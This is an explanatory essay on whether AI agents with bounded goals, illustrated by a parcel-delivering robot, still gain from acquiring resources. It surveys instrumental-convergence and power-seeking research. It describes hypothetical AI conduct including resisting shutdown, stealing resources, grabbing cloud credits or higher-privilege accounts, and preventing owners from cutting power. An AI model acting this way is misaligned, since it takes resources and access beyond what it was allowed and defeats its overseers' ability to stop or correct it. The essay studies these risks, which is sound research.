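# Do Bounded and Easily Satisfied Goals Still Reward Resource Acquisition?

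## The question and the terms it uses

An open question in AI safety is whether agents with limited, easily reached goals still gain something by acquiring energy, money, computing power or influence. Suppose a courier robot has one parcel to deliver across a building, and delivering a second would earn it no credit. Its battery holds enough charge for the trip, and the corridors are usually clear. Does it have any reason to collect spare batteries first?

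The larger question grew out of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Writers on the subject usually illustrate it with an open-ended goal, such as that of a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. For that machine, more metal and energy plainly mean more paperclips. Much real work, such as moving a parcel or fixing a bug, has a definite end. Giving agents small jobs like these is an easy safety measure if the argument about resources applies only to open-ended goals, but it protects people less than it seems to if the argument applies to bounded goals as well.

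### Goals, episodes and rewards

The courier is a goal-conditioned agent, meaning that it receives its goal as an input and that its developers have trained it on many goals. Its goal may be a desk on the second floor on Monday and the loading bay on Tuesday. An agent's policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. The courier's policy also depends on the goal, so researchers write it as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in situation s given goal g. *PPAAS* (2025), a paper on choosing component sizes for analog circuits, explains that this design lets a single universal policy handle many goals, so developers don't have to train a separate policy for each.

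Training proceeds in episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, lasting until training or deployment ends and scores the attempt. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the training process draws a goal at the start of each episode and the agent acts on that goal within a fixed number of steps.

The score is often just yes or no. In the robot-control setting of *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), the reward is 1 when the state is within a set tolerance of the goal and 0 otherwise. The courier, for example, might earn 1 for leaving a parcel within half a metre of the right desk, and leaving it ten centimetres closer would earn nothing more. A goal like this is bounded, meaning that once it is met, doing better adds nothing to the score. A modest goal is a bounded goal that the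 agent can probably reach with what it already has.

Suppose the episode pays 1, once, if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that it arrives. The expected reward is then

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

An agent that maximises expected reward under this scheme therefore maximises only its chance of success. The identity also holds for language models in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where a verifier marks each answer right or wrong and the training objective reduces to the probability that a single answer passes. The question in the prompt corresponds to the courier's delivery address.

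Expected reward can also depend on delay. The discount factor, γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a delivery two steps away is worth 0.81. At γ = 1, delay does not reduce the reward, and expected reward equals the probability of success. When γ is below 1, the agent maximises what *GCHR* (2025), another paper on goal-reaching agents, calls the discounted probability of reaching the goal, in which a late success counts for less than an early one.

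Other reward schemes break the identity even without discounting. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, uses a common alternative that gives 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. The agent loses a point for every step it spends away from the goal, so it has a reason to hurry. If the agent instead receives 1 for every step that the parcel is on the desk, the total reward measures how long the parcel stays there. The case for spare batteries is clearest when only success probability counts, so anyone judging a real agent should find out which reward scheme its developers used.

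### Where the claim about resources comes from

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings the following year, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant only "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is to acquire resources, because all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy, and "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes this argument in its entry *Instrumental convergence* as the central example of the idea.

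Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, uses a chess-playing robot as an example. According to the talk, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and try to steal resources unless its designers take great care. The talk defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. The courier follows the same criterion when its reward is 1 or 0. However, the chess robot is a poor stand-in for the courier because it always has another game to play, while the courier has only one parcel to deliver.

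Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and the wording that later authors tend to quote. An intermediate aim is convergent if achieving it makes success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such aims. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. "A wide range" leaves room for exceptions. Bostrom notes that for agents without an easy way to acquire resources, or without the means to turn them into anything useful, acquiring more may often not be worth the effort. A robot that only has to make a delivery down a short corridor could easily be one of those agents.

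Neither author's argument requires the agent to value resources for their own sake. Arbital gives the example of airline passengers, who all bought tickets. They needed only a destination and the expectation that a ticket would get them there, not a desire for tickets themselves. Similarly, a courier may gather batteries even if its reward doesn't mention them.

The word "resource" covers much more than matter and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, lists computation, information, energy, money, tools and human cooperation. A software agent's resources can be more mundane. In the test tasks of *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), an agent can move cloud credits out of another team's budget or submit a job through an account with higher privileges than its own. For the courier, a resource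 might be a lift pass or a list of closed corridors.

As a working definition, a resource is anything the agent can acquire that raises its chance of reaching goals in general. A spare battery is a resource because it helps with deliveries in general, even if it may not help with this one. Counting only what helps with the current goal would assume an answer to the question. A detour is time or effort spent acquiring a resource before going to the goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that extra options cannot lower the best score an agent could attain if they take no time or effort to acquire, but real acquisition takes time and may provoke a response. The agent needs no detour to use a battery already in its chassis, but it would have to make one to fetch a battery from a store room on another floor.

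### Two opposing intuitions

Extra resources seem useless when a target is near and easy to reach. The courier's battery already covers the corridor several times over, so a spare would go unused, and fetching it would only delay the parcel. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training in order to gain power, makes the argument more generally. Seeking power has downsides, which are much easier to justify for an ambitious goal because it benefits more from each additional resource. The report calls it "quite un-obvious" that goals reward resource acquisition by default. Arbital also accepts part of this argument. An agent might reasonably take only the minimum if it has a penalty on its impact and could satisfy its goals in a bounded region of space and time with bounded effort. The exception requires both properties, and so far the courier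 has only the bounded goal.

However, no delivery is certain. A door may jam, the battery gauge may read high, or a broken lift may force the robot to take a longer route by the ramp. As long as the chance of success is below 1, a spare battery may prevent some of the remaining failures. Arbital gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a single button pressed. For any plan that achieves this with probability 0.999…, another plan uses the mass-energy of one more star and does slightly better. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which implies that even a policy with a goal as simple as fetching coffee would pursue survival. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips and keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has made them. Even Gallow's *Instrumental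 Divergence*, which uses decision theory to challenge the convergence thesis, finds that randomly selected desires still produce a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance, and taking a spare battery seems to be such a choice.

These examples do not all apply equally well to the courier. An agent must survive to fetch any coffee, but most deliveries succeed without a stock of batteries. Bostrom's paperclip agent also keeps acquiring resources only if doing so has no relevant downside and no other action is expected to do better. A trip to the store room does have a downside, and neither intuition is enough to determine whether it outweighs what the battery adds.

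### Whether, how much, and what the agent learned

Someone who points to the short corridor is mostly claiming that a spare battery can't add much to this delivery, while someone who points to the jammed door is claiming that it adds more than zero. Both can be right about the same robot, and neither has yet predicted what a trained robot will do. Arguments about modest goals often shift between how much a resource helps, whether it helps at all, and what a trained system will do, so it is useful to keep these questions separate.

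An incentive exists when an action would raise the agent's expected score, whether or not the agent has learned to take it. For the courier under the simple reward, this depends on whether success is more likely if it goes straight to the desk or if it fetches a battery first, counting every way the detour could cause failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats instrumental value as the same kind of comparison and warns against inferring it from correlation. Successful runs may pass through the store room more often than failed ones even if going there doesn't improve the odds, since something else may explain both the visit and the success.

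Much of the formal literature addresses a broader question than this one. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define POWER as roughly the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from a given state across many reward functions. They then ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. This approach is sensible when nobody knows the agent's goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) similarly describes the appeal of instrumental convergence as a way to predict an agent's intermediate goals while totally ignorant of its final ones. But a person judging the courier knows that its goal is the desk, and a position that serves most goals well may be no better for reaching that one.

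How much the size of an incentive matters depends on the agent. An exact maximiser scored only on success will take a detour that adds one chance in a million as readily as one that adds one chance in ten. If the score also includes something else, such as a penalty for time taken or for entering the store room, that can easily outweigh the tiny gain. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a human example. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare count as well. The amount an agent acquires also matters. A robot that takes one spare battery is very different from one that empties the store, and Thorstad insists that an argument that agents will pursue some power does not show that they will pursue a catastrophic amount.

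Whether a goal rewards acquiring resources is a different question from how a trained system will behave. Thorstad argues that Bostrom moves without support from claiming that certain things would help agents reach their goals to claiming that agents are likely to pursue them. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal policies and leave learned, real-world policies to future work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats whether a learned system recognises an incentive and acts on it as "a separate empirical question".

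An agent may ignore resources that it has an incentive to acquire. For example, a courier that never came across the store room in training may drive past it, even though using it would help. An agent may also gather things that it has no incentive to acquire. Thorstad recounts a case in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys where they were plentiful and ignored the chests.

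In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) follow one language model through successive stages of its training to find out whether reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers makes a model more likely to express instrumental reasoning. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress the difference between what a model can do (capability) and what it tends to choose (propensity). Showing that an agent can acquire cloud credits does not show whether it would do so when an ordinary, permitted route to the goal is available.

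The first check on a particular agent compares the direct route to its goal with the detour of acquiring resources first. The second is whether the definition of success, the discount factor, the episode length or the success threshold (the probability above which the agent treats a plan as good enough) reduces or removes the incentive to take the detour. The remaining checks cover how much the agent would take, what its training taught it, and how the finished agent behaves in a test, which is worth running even if no incentive remains.

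## Comparing the direct route with a detour for resources

Whether the courier robot should fetch a spare battery depends on two probabilities. Let p0 be the probability that the parcel arrives if the robot drives straight to the desk, and p1 the probability that it arrives if the robot visits the store room first. If the reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failure, regardless of time or effort, these probabilities are also the expected rewards. The detour then gives a higher expected reward if p1 is larger than p0, however small the difference.

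Suppose the direct route takes 4 steps and succeeds 95% of the time. Fetching a battery adds 3 steps and raises the chance of success to 99%, because a robot with a spare can take a long diversion if a corridor is blocked. If the episode leaves time for all 7 steps, an agent rewarded only for success does better by fetching the battery. Most reward schemes count something besides success, though, so the higher chance of success has to outweigh any delay, expense or risk the detour adds.

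### Delay, cost and risk

Discounting multiplies a reward by γ for every step before it arrives. If the direct route takes n steps, its expected reward is γ^n × p0. A detour of d extra steps has an expected reward of γ^(n+d) × p1. Dividing both by γ^n gives the condition under which the detour pays:

γ^d × p1 > p0.

The length of the direct route cancels out, so a three-step detour loses the same share of the reward however far away the desk is. An agent that maximises the discounted probability of reaching its goal, the objective described in *GCHR*, follows this rule. For the courier robot at γ = 0.9, the left side is about 0.72 and the right side is 0.95, so it should go straight to the desk. A more patient agent could still prefer the detour for the battery, and the section on discounting shows how patient it must be.

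Now suppose the agent does not discount but pays a cost c for every step, on top of the reward of 1 for a delivery. If it pays for the whole trip even when the delivery fails, the direct route is worth p0 − c × n and the detour is worth p1 − c × (n + d). The detour pays if

p1 − p0 > c × d.

The courier gains 0.04 by taking 3 extra steps, so the detour is worse than the direct route when the penalty per step exceeds about 0.013. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the detour is worth 0.92 and the direct route 0.91. With a penalty of 0.02, the detour is worth 0.85 and the direct route 0.87.

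The detour can also go wrong, for example if the store-room door locks behind the robot. If such a failure has probability r and ends the delivery, the chance of success by way of the store room falls to (1 − r) × p1, which replaces p1 in either condition. With no discounting and no step cost, the robot can accept a risk of about 4% before the direct route becomes better. With a 2% risk, the detour would still be better, with a 97% chance of success, but the largest step cost at which it remains better would be halved.

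The 99% figure makes r easy to forget, because it describes a robot that already has its battery. But r is one reason why a resource can be useful to agents that are unlikely to pursue it, as Thorstad objects to Bostrom. Gallow gives the personal example that a billion dollars might help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take a lot of time and probably fail. In this case p1 is high, but d and r are high too.

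Tarsney models the same trade-off for an agent whose goal nobody knows. The agent can stay where it is, or risk a bad outcome for a chance at a stronger position, one from which it could do better whatever it wanted. Tarsney shows that any agent that maximises expected utility, and is not indifferent between all outcomes, will take the risk if it is small enough. If a delivery is worth 1 and a failure 0, this choice becomes the comparison between (1 − r) × p1 and p0. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can strengthen an agent's position, but admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every end. The courier's owner doesn't need that assumption, and can measure how often the robot reaches its desk with and without a spare.

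Gallow also points out that whether something is worth pursuing depends on the agent's other options. p0 should therefore be the success rate of the best plan that acquires nothing, which may not be the shortest one. Suppose the courier could take a wider corridor that is rarely blocked, with a route of 5 steps and a 98% success rate. Compared with this route, the trip to the store room adds one percentage point and takes 2 more steps, so it is the best of the three plans only if the penalty per step is below 0.005. Comparing the battery with the shortest route alone would overestimate the incentive to get it.

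### The price of a failed delivery

The importance of a step cost of 0.013 depends on how it compares with the loss from a failed delivery, and reward schemes differ a great deal in how they set the two. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies agents that try to reach a goal but may get stuck where they can no longer reach it. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.) The paper contrasts two ways of treating failure.

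In the first case, failure has a finite penalty. Someone has an expensive ticket to a concert in another city but remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time. An ordinary flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the traveler could easily miss the connection. Since missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, Kolobov and colleagues conclude that a rational agent would take the ordinary flight. In the second case, no finite penalty is large enough. Their example is a team planning to climb Mount Everest, where failure may mean death. The team should first find the plans with the highest chance of success, and consider cost only to choose among those.

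We can rewrite the courier's numbers in this form. Let each step carry a penalty of 1 and a failed delivery a penalty of D. The direct route then has an expected penalty of 4 + 0.05 × D, and the detour 7 + 0.01 × D. These are equal when D is 75. So the robot gains from fetching the battery if its reward scheme penalizes one failed delivery more than 75 extra steps, which is the same break-even point as before, since 1/75 is about 0.013.

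A finite penalty for failure can leave an agent indifferent between a risky plan and a certain one. Kolobov and colleagues describe an agent choosing between a plan that costs 1 and works half the time and a plan that costs 3 and always works. If the penalty for failure is 4, both plans have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the certain one. They also prove that above some finite penalty, the best plans are exactly those an Everest climber would choose. That threshold depends on the problem, but in their experiments a penalty of 500 was high enough for every problem in two standard sets of planning tasks.

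This result should worry developers who use penalties to make an agent more reliable. Raising the penalty for a lost parcel also increases the number of extra steps the courier will take for a small improvement in its chance of delivery. Above the threshold, the number of steps only breaks ties between equally reliable plans, so the courier will take a very long detour for a tiny gain in reliability if it has the time.

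Some reward schemes penalise failure without an explicit penalty for it. In *DISCOVER* (2025), a paper on training agents to reach difficult goals, the agent loses a point for every step on which it has not reached its goal, and the episode ends when it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of steps. An agent that gets stuck therefore loses a point for every step of the episode. Under this scheme, the courier would lose 4.8 points on average by the direct route in a 20-step episode, and about 7.1 by the detour. In a 200-step episode, it would lose 13.8 by the direct route and about 8.9 by the detour. The detour becomes the better choice when episodes last at least 79 steps. A scheme that seems only to reward speed can therefore favour collecting batteries, because getting stuck is the slowest outcome. The section on episode length covers deadlines and second attempts, which also change the comparison.

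### An easier goal leaves less to gain

No resource can raise the chance of success above 1, so the gain from a detour cannot exceed 1 − p0. For the courier this limit is 0.05, and the battery provides 0.04 of it by preventing four out of five failures. The table shows easier and harder deliveries, assuming the battery still prevents the same share of failures and takes 3 extra steps to fetch. Each of the last two columns gives a break-even value, assuming the quantity in the other column is zero and the agent does not discount.

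| Success by direct route | Success with battery | Gain | Break-even cost per step | Break-even risk of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.13 | 44% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.04 | 0.013 | 4% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.008 | 0.0027 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.0008 | 0.00027 | 0.08% |

The gain shrinks with each row but never reaches zero, so an agent with no penalty for time, effort or risk would fetch the battery in all four cases. On the easiest deliveries, though, even a tiny penalty for each step would keep the robot out of the store room.

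The limit can also rule out a detour without knowing how much the resource would help. Even a resource that made success certain would not be worth fetching if γ^d is no greater than p0, if the total cost c × d is at least 1 − p0, or if the risk r is at least 1 − p0. For the base courier, this rules out every three-step detour with a cost of 0.017 or more per step, and every detour with a 5% or greater chance of ending the delivery. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about agents that might gain nearly unlimited power: most would be tempted to seek it, but not those that can already expect very good results without it, or those for which seeking it is very costly. An agent with a modest goal already has very good prospects, so a fairly small cost may be enough to deter it.

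Modest and open-ended goals differ here, because a paperclip maximiser's gain from more metal has no such limit. To outweigh the maximiser's incentive, a developer needs to know how many paperclips it could make, whereas for the courier the developer only needs to know how often it already fails.

### When the incentive disappears

Setting costs aside, the gain is exactly zero in two situations. One is when the direct route is already certain to succeed (p0 = 1). A simulated corridor with no obstacles may meet this condition, but a real one almost never does.

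The other is that the resource has nothing to do with the way the task fails. If the courier fails only when someone has locked the office door, a spare battery leaves its chances at 95%. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) check for this formally with a diagram that has nodes for the agent's decision, its score and other features of the world, joined by arrows from causes to effects. They prove that an agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control a feature only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to that feature and on to the score. In the locked-door case, the courier's decision affects how many batteries it has, but no path leads from the batteries to the delivery.

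Developers can sometimes create this situation on purpose by breaking the path. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is scored on users' clicks. It may gain by changing users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. They propose scoring the system instead on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences, so that changing anyone's opinions no longer helps. Giving the courier robot a chassis with no room for a second battery would break the path at the other end, because the robot's decision could no longer affect how much charge it carried.

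A complete path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure how strong the incentive is, so someone who finds a path still needs p0 and p1. A path is also harder to rule out for some resources than for others. For example, a battery can't open a locked door, but a master key certainly would, and money might if it were used to pay a caretaker.

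An agent may take resources even when it gains nothing from them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that can gather resources from regions of the world whose condition it doesn't care about. Some of its actions yield more resources than they use, as solar panels do when they return more energy than it took to make them. The authors prove that if such actions fit with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan includes gathering resources. When the resources bring no gain, gathering them does no harm, so the agent can gather them or not. If they would allow a strictly better outcome than the agent could achieve without them, every best plan includes gathering them.

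This model is deterministic and only the final state counts, so delay carries no penalty. An agent that could deliver its one parcel without outside resources would have nothing left to improve, and the stronger theorem would not apply to it. The courier differs because it fails 5% of the time, which leaves room for improvement, and because its detour may carry a penalty. When a resource is useless, even a negligible penalty per step breaks the tie in favour of the direct route, so an exact maximiser will not fetch the resource.

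The incentive is hardest to remove when acquiring the resource takes no time and carries no risk. Suppose staff leave a charged spare on the robot's dock, where the robot can attach it as it sets off. Then d and r are both zero, and all the conditions reduce to p1 > p0. Heavier discounting or a larger penalty per step won't change this, because attaching the spare adds no steps. Software agents may often be in this position. An agent can ask for far more memory or much broader permissions than a job needs with the same single request it would use to ask for the right amount.

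Gallow finds this kind of case uninteresting. Free abilities never make an agent worse off, but Gallow notes that this is also true of birthday candles, and nobody expects a superintelligence to collect those. Gallow adds that extra options are often not free, since an agent has to spend effort choosing among them and may provoke resentment or competition. Both points are fair for an agent weighing many aims. However, a resource that isn't free is still worth taking if the gain outweighs the drawbacks, and a reward that counts only deliveries includes no penalty for resentment.

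The remaining option is to penalize the agent for taking the resource itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their stronger theorem to an agent that cares about the region it would take from, and find that it still gathers resources if the gain exceeds the most it could lose there. For the courier with a spare on its dock, a penalty of 0.04 per battery would cancel the gain. A penalty above 0.05 would outweigh the gain from any resource, because no resource could add more than 0.05. But someone has to list the resources in advance, and a robot penalized for taking batteries may still be able to borrow another robot's charging slot without penalty.

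### Robustness and control over what people need

Whether fetching just one battery counts as seeking power depends on what "power" means. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) separate three meanings that arguments about AI often mix together.

- **Resource control power** is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions and movements. A president has a great deal of it.
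- **Goal robust power** is being in a position to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change.
- **Goal agnostic power** is being likely, in the eyes of an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal, to get whatever it wants.

The detour test measures the second of these. It keeps the goal fixed and compares how often the agent would reach it with and without the detour, across all the things that could go wrong. In Levinstein and Rushing's example, two people take a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, the one with money can still catch the flight. The money matters because it lets the traveller change plans, just as the courier's battery lets it change plans when a corridor is blocked.

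The contrasting example is someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home. This person can plan every step in advance and need not prepare for surprises. In the test's terms, p0 is so close to 1 that there is little left to gain. But the bread might be mouldy, so a second loaf would still help slightly. A person would not go to the shop for such a small improvement, because the walk is a nuisance. An agent that maximised only its chance of having a sandwich, with no penalty for the walk, would go. The example is convincing partly because people take their time into account without being told to.

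The courier is somewhere between the traveller and the sandwich-maker. Levinstein and Rushing say that goal robust power is generally worth pursuing for a distant goal, and they use chess to show why. In the opening, a player tries to control the centre of the board because nobody can foresee how the game will develop. Near the end, with few pieces left, the player can aim directly at checkmate. A short delivery is more like the endgame. Fewer things can go wrong in 4 steps than in 400, so the courier usually has less to protect against.

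What makes an agent robust also depends on its goal and its abilities. A car helps someone get to work on time only if that person can drive, and money is not much use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. An agent can sometimes be robust without acquiring anything. A traveller who tries the train first can still take a taxi if the train fails, whereas taking the taxi first means giving up the train. The wider corridor protects the courier in the same way.

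For this reason Levinstein and Rushing doubt that robustness has to lead to control over things people need. They imagine a mathematician who wants to spend a lifetime proving theorems. The mathematician would cross the street for ten million dollars, but might not give up years of work to become rich. The money is equally useful in both cases, but the second detour is much longer. They also imagine an AI that calculates digits of π and needs a steady supply of computer chips. It might seize the chip factories, but it might do better by making sure a healthy economy keeps producing them.

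They do not treat this as a guarantee. An AI might need large amounts of a material that people also need, or might see people as a threat to its survival. In either case, robustness and control could require the same actions. They conclude that without knowing an agent's goal and how the agent could reliably achieve it, people should stay agnostic about whether it would seek dangerous power. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would do so in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

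Someone judging the courier knows much more than that and can ask who else uses the store room. The battery adds 0.04 to the courier's chance of success whether it is one of forty on a shelf or the last one in the building. If it is the last one, taking it may leave another machine without power, and the courier's reward will not reflect that loss unless its developers have included it.

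## Defining success and when it is settled

So far the courier robot has fetched its battery before the delivery, and the comparison has ended when the robot reaches the desk. But a reward of 1 for a delivered parcel doesn't specify when the robot should stop working. After putting the parcel down, it could drive back to read the label again, or wait by the desk in case someone moves the parcel. If either would raise its expected reward, anything that helps it reread the label or guard the parcel is also useful. Even a goal as small as delivering one parcel may therefore reward endless work.

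### Counting a million paperclips

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers limiting the paperclip maximiser's goal to one million paperclips. Bostrom argues that there would still be "no reason for the AI to cease activity" on reaching the target, unless its motivation is of a special kind or its goal also penalises very wide-ranging effects on the world.

An agent learns how many paperclips exist only through fallible senses and memory. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes the central step of the argument, which is that a sensible Bayesian agent, meaning one that revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. Another count is therefore worth slightly more than stopping, and if nothing else affects the score, the agent counts again. Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to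 think through obscure ways it might have failed, and calls this kind of outcome infrastructure profusion. A smaller target doesn't help, whether it is the 32 paperclips of Bostrom's 2012 paper or the ten in *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book.

Checking a parcel raises the expected reward only if the robot might find a mistake and can then correct it. Looking at the parcel doesn't move it to the right desk, nor does it make the robot more confident on average. A robot that is 99% sure will usually become a little surer after looking and occasionally much less sure, and these changes average out.

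Suppose the courier robot leaves 1% of parcels at the wrong desk. Each check catches nine in ten of the remaining mistakes, and the robot can always correct what it finds. The first check adds 0.009 to the chance of success, the second adds 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The total approaches 0.01, but every check adds something, so an agent with no penalty for checking would keep checking forever. If each check takes two steps and each step reduces the reward by 0.001, only the first check is worth making.

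These figures assume that a new check can catch what the last one missed. A robot that misreads a smudged label will probably misread it again with the same camera. After a while, another look is useless but a better camera would still help, so checking further requires acquiring resources.

The wording of the target affects which resources are useful. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, the agent can guard against falling short by making more, as Bostrom expects. If the goal is exactly a million, one extra paperclip means failure, so the agent has to count. The IEET commentary also mentions a range, from 800,000 to 1.5 million. If an agent aimed for the middle, only an enormous miscount would matter, and its remaining doubts would mostly be about far-fetched possibilities, such as having hallucinated the whole factory. A wide range doesn't remove the incentive to check, but it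 can make that incentive small enough for ordinary drawbacks to outweigh it.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objects that nobody would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximiser. The owner probably wouldn't, but the bill restrains the agent only if the agent's score includes it or the owner will cut the power. An agent that still has something to gain from running has a reason to stop the owner from doing so.

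### The broom and the cauldron

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI with its operators' goals, makes the same point with water. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk by Soares, borrows the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's version the broom runs a program that looks through the available actions, predicts the score each would earn, and picks a high one. A full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one 0, with nothing extra for overfilling. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to push the figure higher. The slides by Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, put this as an inequality, where EU stands for expected utility,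 the average score the broom expects:

EU(99.99% chance of full) > EU(99.9% chance of full).

The difference of 0.0009 decides what the broom does only because nothing else counts. Soares also lists some of what Mickey would have wanted to count, including −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. With the flood included, a bucket that adds 0.0009 is worth pouring only if it raises the chance of a flood by less than 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000, so the broom would stop early. Soares presents the missing terms and the maximising of expected utility as two separate difficulties, but fixing the first makes the second much less harmful.

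The cauldron example comes from MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk in which Eliezer Yudkowsky concedes that a cartoon is fictional evidence. The argument therefore depends on the inequality, which describes an exact maximiser. Soares's program only has to find a relatively high-scoring action in the time available, so a rough search might well miss an improvement of 0.0009. The prediction becomes more plausible as the search improves.

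Soares says the broom might keep pouring because the cauldron may have a leak or because "full" may require water slightly above the brim. A developer can deal with the brim by specifying a water level, much as the half-metre tolerance defines a delivery for the courier. But the water may still leak out later, so the developer also has to specify when the level counts.

Soares's remedy is to give the agent a "Task", a goal bounded in space, time, fulfillability and the effort required to fulfil it. The slides don't define these four terms, but they are fairly easy to apply to the courier. The bounds in space and time mean that only this parcel's position in this building at 5 pm counts. Fulfillability means that some achievable state, such as a parcel within half a metre of the desk, earns the full score. A bound on effort means that a limited amount of driving and charge is enough to fulfil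 the goal.

The original broom arguably had two of these already, since it had one cauldron to fill and could not score more than 1, but it still flooded the workshop. A time limit would have given it less time to pour. Only the bound on effort addresses the inequality directly, and it is the hardest to write because no finite effort raises a real probability to 1. The developer must subtract effort from the score, cap it from outside, or accept a probability below 1, which the section on good-enough plans discusses.

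Readers of *Superintelligence 12* proposed caps of this kind. One suggested limiting the energy the AI uses or the matter it moves, including all activity under its control. Without that last condition, the courier could send another robot to do the extra driving. Another reader suggested limits on computing cycles, energy and the area the AI may touch while making ten paperclips. An agent under a cap can still gain from using its whole allowance, but the developer chooses how large that allowance is.

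Bostrom's other exception, a penalty for wide-ranging effects, has proved hard to define. In his talk, Yudkowsky first considers counting how many things in the agent's model of the world an action disturbs. That fails once the agent learns about gravity, because moving any particle has a slight effect on all the others, so every action gets the same penalty. He then considers measuring how much the world differs from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Under that rule, an agent that cures a patient's cancer has a reason to make sure the patient dies anyway. For the same reason, a courier might deliver the parcel and then stop anyone from opening it.

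Another reader of the notes thinks all this is needlessly complicated, and suggests telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The reader argues that if the AI can't understand the second half of that instruction, there is no reason to think it can understand the first. This is a reasonable point about an agent that takes its goal from an English sentence, because one system interprets both halves. It has less force for an agent whose score comes from a sensor or a script. MIRI notes that an AI may learn a lot about human concepts without changing the objective it pursues. For example, a courier may understand that its owner wants it to stop and still gain from another check.

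The slides add that the bounds must apply to the agent's internal routines as well as to its main goal. Suppose the courier's developers score its separate power-management routine on the total charge available. That routine would favour gathering batteries without limit, even if the delivery goal gave no reason to gather any.

### Milk, deadlines and inspections

Gallow describes an AI whose goal seems to avoid the problem. It wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own thinking, hoarding resources or inventing new technology would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. In terms of the courier example, each step of a detour carries a penalty, and the gain from the detour is too small to outweigh it.

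This works for detours before the delivery that don't save time overall, but it doesn't cover what happens after the delivery. The AI would still take a scooter parked by the door if that were faster. Once the milk is in the fridge, or the AI believes it is, more checking no longer keeps the customer waiting. If the AI has made a mistake, such as leaving the milk at the wrong house, checking gets the milk to the customer sooner. "As soon as possible" favors speed but doesn't set an end point, so the AI would fetch the milk first and might then gather resources to make sure that it had. Gallow's example has this problem of over-verification as much as Bostrom's does.

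A deadline seems like the natural fix. If the instruction is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, then after ten minutes the AI has either delivered it or failed. Whether the AI still has reason to keep checking after that depends on what it is rewarded for.

Suppose the courier robot earns 1 if the parcel is in fact on the desk at 5 pm. At 5.01 it can still discover a mistake but can no longer correct it in time, so checking again would be worth nothing if the robot were certain of the time. But it can't be certain, and if its clock is fast, it may still have time to correct a mistake. If it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to having made a mistake and a 1 in 10,000 chance to its clock being fast, one more check could raise its chance of success by up to 1 in 10 million. Bostrom's argument about paperclips therefore also applies to a goal with a deadline, but almost any drawback to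 checking would outweigh so small a gain.

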